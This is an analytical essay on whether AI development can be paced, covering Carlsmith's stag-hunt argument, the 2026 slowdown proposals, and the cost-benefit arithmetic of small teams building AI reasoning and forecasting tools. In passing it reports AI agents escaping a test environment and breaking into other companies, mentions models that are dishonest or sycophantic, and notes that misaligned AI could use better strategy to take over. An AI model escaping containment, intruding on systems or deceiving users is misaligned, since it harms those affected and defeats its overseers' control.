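The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers in a 2026 essay whether countries could restrain AI development. He thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma.

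In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The table gives a country's expected score if it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared outcome at 75 and extinction at zero, and has an even chance of winning if both rush. All the numbers except Carlsmith's extinction risks are illustrative.

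| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| Country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

A country should rush if it expects its rival to rush, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. Once both have made the same choice, neither would want to change course alone. But a government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk would score 100 by rushing while its rival held back, and only 75 if it held back too. Carlsmith accepts that one such government can spoil the cooperation.

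He is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country, where a neutral agency could approve each step, much as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear power. Internationally, he thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, because algorithms keep improving and secret research is hard to detect. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

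Restraint also has drawbacks that could weaken support for it. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing it worldwide would concentrate power in one country or coalition, and that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort.

### The proposals of 2026

The debate became much more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training as a result. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

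The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its reason is that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies must slow down. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had current models to study. His second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build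 the next one.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Develop ways to slow AI development if necessary | A request to the American government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced development | A bill before Congress, not law |
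| White House accord, September | Have companies police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight | Voluntary, with six companies signed up |
| Amodei's outline, November | Require audits and a waiting period, and let the government block training | A proposal |
| Anthropic's own measures, November | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and delay training the next model by six weeks | Voluntary, at one company |

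None of these measures is binding. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays as "no new laws, no real enforcement". California, New York and Illinois do have binding laws on frontier AI, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can comply with them without slowing down.

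The proposals have powerful supporters. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its general direction. On the day the second essay was published, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

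Some opponents think the proposals go too far. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups couldn't. Others think the proposals don't go nearly far enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development immediately, then try to negotiate with China. Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

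Even the full waiting period might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

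A company's rivals will probably keep building for now, but policy may change. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the pace of AI soon, although he says nobody has yet worked out what that would involve.

### What a slower field does to the speed-up

A slowdown would weaken the reply, because others would take longer to find a project's technique and each step forward would save more calendar days. The table below shows by how much, beginning with the earlier worked example's starting point. That example gave a 5% chance that nobody else finds the technique in time, which is about right if the threshold is nine months away.

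If the whole field moved at half the pace, ten days of work would take 20, the 90-day lag would become 180 days, and the threshold would be 18 months away. The chance that nobody else finds the technique would stay at 5%, because others would have twice as long to look but would search half as fast.

| Case | Chance nobody else finds it | Size of step | Boost to pace | Lag | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
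| Present pace | 5% | 10 days | 0.5% | 90 days | 0.9 days |
| Whole field at half pace | 5% | 20 days | 0.5% | 180 days | 1.9 days |
| Half pace, technique used mainly by developers outside the limits | 5% | 20 days | 1% | 180 days | 2.7 days |
| Leading companies slow down, but an outsider is still nine months from the threshold | 22% | 10 days | 0.5% | 180 days | 2.9 days |

In the second case, the speed-up and the time left both double, so the project still shortens the remaining time by about 0.3%. But the number of days lost also doubles, so safety researchers and governments lose twice as much work if they keep working at their normal speed, as they should during a slowdown meant to help them.

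The third case takes into account who is still making progress. Suppose people outside the restricted companies now make 10% of all progress, and the companies slow down until the total pace has halved. The outsiders' share is then 20%, so a technique that helps them as much as before boosts the slower field's progress by 1% instead of 0.5%.

The reply is weakest in the last case, where most of the people who would have found the technique work at companies that have slowed down, but a developer that ignores the limits hasn't slowed down. The project is then much more likely to give that developer something it wouldn't otherwise have had in time.

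How much a better technique speeds up development depends on what the rules limit. If a government allows each new level of capability only on a fixed date, a better technique doesn't make companies that obey the rules reach it any sooner. If it limits computing power instead, every improvement in algorithms lets developers do more within the limit. The ten-day step was a 7.4% gain in training efficiency, at a time when developers were also buying more chips. For a developer with fixed computing power whose algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, the same gain is worth about 25 days. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power could tighten as algorithms improve, but regulators would have to know about the improvements, which they would at least for published ones.

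A team can account for the chance of a slowdown without predicting whether one will happen. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the whole field will soon move at half the pace, its estimate in this example rises from 0.9 to 1.2 days. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the lag. It is much larger for a team whose method would especially help developers outside an agreement. Such a team might plan to stop publishing if an agreement comes into force.

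### Whether talk of inevitability makes restraint less likely

The outcome of a stag hunt depends on what each side expects the other to do. Carlsmith therefore warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling: if American officials keep saying that China will obviously race, the United States will race too, and so may China. The table of scores shows how this could happen even if both governments would rather hold back.

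This is an argument about incentives, and Carlsmith offers no measurements to support it. Laboratory experiments give it some indirect support, since in games where players can pay into a common fund, many people contribute more when they expect others to. But students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how trillion-dollar companies behave, let alone governments.

Events in 2026 fit the idea but don't prove it. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', when no rival had yet agreed to do the same. Seventeen days later, six companies signed an accord that also called for outside evaluators. His example may have made it easier for the others to sign, but the July break-ins had frightened the whole industry, and the White House had its own reasons for wanting an agreement. If expectations alone kept companies from slowing down, Altman's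 quick agreement should have led to a larger slowdown than it did.

A small team that calls its work harmless because "AI is inevitable" will hardly affect relations between America and China, but a well-known researcher who says it to officials or to colleagues at a frontier developer might have more influence. Either can defend a project with the weaker claim that, under present policy, other developers will probably build the same thing within a few months. They can then still support a slowdown, but would need to check their estimate again if one began.

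## Whether the benefits would also arrive anyway

A builder who expects others to build the same thing within a few months also has to defend premise 6, that the project has benefits beyond those that would come from others building it instead.

### Three claims that are hard to combine

The critic who saw a tension in how people defend work on messy reasoning, writing in 2026, finds it hard to believe all of these claims at once:

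- A small team can easily improve a skill such as messy reasoning, because AI companies neglect it.
- The skill overlaps with general capability.
- AI companies have already found the easy improvements in general capability.

If a small team can easily improve messy reasoning, and messy reasoning is part of general capability, then AI companies have missed an easy improvement.

A builder can answer the objection by giving up any one of the claims. If the work is very hard, it will probably fail, and the critic accepts that a failed project only wastes time and money. If the skill doesn't overlap with general capability, the builder has no acceleration to excuse, but this is difficult to show because results are mixed on how far narrow training spreads to other skills.

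The builder can also consistently admit that the companies have missed something and say that they will find it soon, since a company can overlook an idea in March and find it in June. The objection shows that some easy gains remain, but the companies may still find them quickly. If they take three months, however, the project gives its users a head start of only three months.

### Choosing work that lasts

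Builders who want a longer head start can look for work that nobody else is about to do, as Finnveden recommends. Finnveden's two tests for a durable improvement are that more computing power won't solve the problem by default and that industry doesn't already have a strong incentive to solve it. The first test comes from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in which methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Finnveden expects much of the work that improves epistemic tools today to stop mattering within a couple of years.

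This is good advice for getting a benefit, but it leads teams to choose the projects for which the reply is weakest. With dangerous AI nine months away, the chance that nobody else finds a method in time is 69% if others would take two years on average, compared with 5% if they would take 90 days. A team that has followed Finnveden's advice successfully can't say that its method was coming anyway.

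Forethought's appendices on AI tools give similar advice, which raises a similar difficulty. Because models change so quickly, the appendices favour general work, such as curating good datasets, over scaffolding designed for one model. Deep learning, for instance, made older translation software obsolete. A good dataset lasts because people can train later models on it, but frontier developers can train on it too. Model-specific scaffolding may be useless in a year, but it also gives other developers less.

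Whether a durable project also speeds up general AI depends on why companies neglect the problem. A project needn't help general AI at all if companies neglect the problem because hardly anyone would pay for a solution, as with a tool for comparing rival parties' manifestos. But when companies want a solution and haven't found one, as with training for reasoning without checkable answers, a durable benefit probably comes with a durable acceleration of general AI.

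### What a temporary lead is worth

Christiano defended his work on RLHF by saying that doing things sooner matters, and so does doing them "in a different way". If neither mattered, he argued, scaling up language models would have made no difference to general AI either, because people would have done it for other reasons.

Doing something differently can still matter after the lag is over, if other people build on the first version. Forethought gives the example of AI agents made from scaffolding around a language model, which are more transparent than agents trained end to end because their steps are fairly easy to inspect. An early success with scaffolded agents might persuade others to build them too. But Forethought warns that well-funded companies often determine which design wins, and that promoting a design may affect general AI progress more than building a single application would.

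Being early also has some lasting advantages for epistemic tools. A forecaster that starts publishing in January will have three months of graded forecasts by April. A rival that starts in April can test itself on past questions, but the results are weaker evidence. Finnveden also suggests that people may accept a powerful new method more readily before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict. A political party might agree to let an AI check its economic claims, then refuse once it had seen the results. Finnveden thinks these arguments for lasting effects are plausible but less solid than the case that good judgement matters.

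Other benefits last only as long as the lead. Forethought describes three ways in which a project's lead can disappear:

- Companies may already be filling the most valuable gaps.
- A project may displace similar commercial work. If a charity releases a tool in January, a company that planned to release one in March might cancel it, and by summer the world may be no better off.
- Automation may make the tool trivial to copy later.

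Forethought points out that the market might take a year or two to adjust. A head start of that length would have been a modest advantage when people expected decades of gradual progress. It could now cover most of the time left before AI can replace AI companies' human researchers, which some forecasters expect in 2027. Automation may make the market adjust faster, though, because coding agents can already copy much of what a small software team does. Forethought therefore suggests work that depends on people or on slow biological experiments, because AI will probably automate that work later.

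Even a lead that soon disappears can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. Suppose companies are negotiating over how to slow down, and a tool helps them find terms they can all accept. Having the tool two months earlier could decide whether they agree before the most dangerous systems arrive, and it might achieve very little if it came after the talks had collapsed.

This makes the benefit of any particular lead hard to predict, but the average benefit can still be proportional to the lead's length. If an important decision is equally likely to come on any of the next 270 days, and a project delivers a tool 90 days early, there is a one in three chance that the decision will come during those 90 days, when the tool is available only because of the project. With a 30-day lead, the chance is one in nine. A team that knows the date of a summit can improve these odds by aiming to have the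 tool ready by then.

### Comparing the lead with the speed-up

Suppose a team releases a forecaster 90 days before anyone else would have released an equally good one. During those 90 days, its methods make general AI progress 0.5% faster. Users get the tool 90 days sooner, and general AI comes 0.45 days sooner.

If the tool arrives *L* days before the rival's would have, and speeds up AI progress by a fraction *g*, users gain *L* days with the tool and everyone loses *gL* days of preparation. Users therefore gain 1/*g* days with the tool for each day of preparation lost, or 200 days if *g* is 0.5%. This ratio is the same for any *L*, so if the rival would have taken a year instead of 90 days, both the benefit and the harm would be about four times as large.

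A short lag shrinks a project's benefit and harm together, so it can make the project too small to bother with, but it can't make a good project bad. The most important factor is how much the tool speeds up general progress.

A day with one more tool is worth much less than a day of everybody's preparation, so a ratio of 200 doesn't mean that the benefits are 200 times the harm. If 5,000 people are preparing for advanced AI and each loses 0.45 days, together they lose 2,250 days of work. To make up for that over 90 days, the tool has to be worth as much as 25 extra people working full time. A forecasting tool that made all 5,000 people 0.5% more productive would just make up for the loss.

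Some tools would easily pass this test. A forecaster that stopped one government from making a serious mistake about AI could be worth far more than 25 researchers. But a forecaster that a few hundred enthusiasts use for fun would fail, even with a *g* of only 0.5%.

The comparison assumes that people start using the tool at once. A small team might need 60 days to find users, while a large company could add its version to a chatbot that people already use. The team's users would gain only 30 days, but other developers could have read the team's paper on the first day. The tool would then have to be worth 75 extra people instead of 25.

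It also assumes that extra people can make up for lost time, which they sometimes can't. In one safety researcher's simplified model, with illustrative numbers, solving a problem takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of those in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. The same distinction applies to much current work. Persuading governments to pause AI, raising money for a new research programme and developing technology to verify what data centres are doing all take time, and a forecaster may do little to speed them up.

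### When the method is new

The lag no longer cancels out if a project leaves AI permanently further ahead. A novel method does this if nobody else finds it before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

Let *p* be the chance of this, *S* the size of the step in days of ordinary progress, and *H* the average head start that users get. General AI then comes *gH* + *pS* days sooner. The ratio of days gained with the tool to days of preparation lost falls from 1/*g* to

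1 / (*g* + *pS*/*H*)

The table assumes a threshold nine months (270 days) away. Users have a head start of 90 days if another group finds the method and 270 days if nobody does. The last column shows how many extra full-time people the tool would have to be worth if 5,000 people are preparing. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Project | *g* | *p* | *S* | Average head start | Speed-up | Extra people needed |
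|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that others will certainly match | 0.5% | 0 | 10 days | 90 days | 0.45 days | 25 |
| Tool that others will very probably match | 0.5% | 5% | 10 days | 99 days | 1.0 days | 50 |
| Novel training method | 0.5% | 50% | 10 days | 180 days | 5.9 days | 164 |
| Helping ministries use existing tools | 0.005% | 80% | 0 days | 234 days | 17 minutes | 0.25 |

Users of the novel method get a head start twice as long as users of the first tool, but the speed-up is 13 times as large. Most of the speed-up comes from the step that nobody else would have made in time. If the method also makes AI research 1.5% faster, as the earlier rough calculation for a ten-day step suggested, it has to be worth 214 people.

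The method could still be justified, since a way to get trustworthy advice on questions nobody can check might well be worth more than 214 researchers. But the team would have to argue that the method's benefit is unusually large, and could no longer rely on a short lag to keep the harm small.

Secrecy can improve the ratio by letting users have the tool while other developers learn less about it. Keeping a training method secret would reduce both *g* and *S*. The head start might also be longer, because rivals would have less to copy.

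### Advancing judgement before other skills

Some safety researchers want to improve AI's judgement because they are concerned about the order in which AI skills will arrive. They don't consider it a serious objection that better judgement is coming anyway, if it would come too late without their work.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny made this case in 2026. They want AI systems to be able to take over safety research before more dangerous capabilities appear. Such systems would need to be good at technical research and messy conceptual questions, and broadly do what people intend. They think it is safer to hand the work to less capable models, so they favour advancing the skills that safety research needs without raising general capability too much. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

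Suppose AI would become good enough to do safety research in 300 days and extremely dangerous in 330. A project brings the first date forward by 40 days and the second by five. The period in which AI can help with safety research before it becomes extremely dangerous grows from 30 days to 65. Everyone has five fewer days to prepare, but safety researchers have 35 more days of AI help. Premise 1 is true in this case, because someone would have developed the skill without the project, but the benefit of the project is still large.

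Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggests a different use. He thinks AI systems with better strategic judgement might recognise that letting AI rapidly improve itself is too dangerous while nobody understands alignment well enough. They could then help persuade people to pause. Dai warns that this could backfire badly if the systems aren't aligned, because better strategy would also help them take over.

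WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* (2026) likewise argues for steering improvements in reasoning, which its author expects to continue anyway. Because better reasoning can help both safety researchers and a misaligned AI, the post proposes looking for qualities of reasoning that favour safe AI over unsafe AI. This gives builders a better target than reasoning in general, but they would still have to find such a quality and improve it without improving everything else.

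The critic who set out the three conflicting claims doubts that AI's lack of skill will be the main obstacle to safety research. People also have to trust the AI that does the research, and current models can be dishonest or tell users what they want to hear. If trust is the main obstacle, the 35 extra days in the example would help little, because nobody could safely use them. The critic also expects models to acquire the skill by the time it matters most, either through general progress or because companies deliberately train them in research judgement.

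That last point is premise 1 used against the project's benefits, and it is less convincing than the point about trust. Greenblatt and Stastny could agree that the skill will arrive by default and still want it 40 days earlier. But earlier judgement doesn't help if the AI can't be trusted with the work. The critic argues that direct work on alignment would help at least as much, with less risk of acceleration.

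The critic also doubts that persuasive AI would particularly help people who want a pause. AI companies have the most computing power and may keep their best models private, so they could argue for their own position more effectively. This is a stronger objection to a tool that helps campaigners than to Dai's idea, in which the AI systems themselves would recognise the danger. Dai's idea depends more on whether the systems would say so honestly and whether the companies would listen.

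### Adoption, interfaces and trust

Builders can avoid most of these difficulties by working on how people use AI instead of how well it reasons. Finnveden treats this as a separate category, covering how widely people use what AI discovers and whether they trust it to the right degree. Finnveden wrote much more about improving AI's abilities because of how the piece came about, not because that work seemed more important.

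Finnveden suggests testing whether a chatbot leaves people better informed. Researchers would let some people discuss a topic with the chatbot, then ask them related questions. If they did worse than people who hadn't used it, the chatbot might be misleading them, even if each of its statements was true. Ordinary fact-checking misses this problem, and researchers could run the test without improving the model.

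Trust also depends on who does the checking. Finnveden wants organisations with different political loyalties to be able to verify how an AI reached its conclusions, so that people who distrust one organisation can rely on another. An AI company could pay for this, but it can't do the independent checking itself. Finnveden also suggests laws against paying a developer to make its AI speak well of whoever pays. A better model won't bring about the independent checks or the laws.

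It can also matter who gets a tool first. If a government can use powerful AI advice a year before the opposition can, the government may become harder to hold to account. A team that helps both adopt the tool at about the same time does something useful even if it doesn't make the AI more capable.

Teaching institutions to use forecasts well mostly becomes more valuable as general models improve. A ministry that has learned to ask good questions, record its predictions and check how they turned out can switch to a better forecaster when a frontier developer releases one, and get more from it. A small team that has built its own forecaster may find that the new model leaves it without a purpose.

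Some of the effort will still be wasted. Finnveden worries that making today's models useful to important institutions may take a lot of tedious work that doesn't carry over to later models, and thinks it may be better to refine tools elsewhere before offering them to governments. For example, an interface that compensates for a model's poor citations will lose much of its value once models cite sources properly. Training officials to notice when a citation doesn't support a claim should remain useful for longer.

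Adoption can also do harm without speeding up AI. Officials who rely on a bad forecasting tool may make worse decisions than they did without one, so a team that promotes a tool has to test whether it is reliable.
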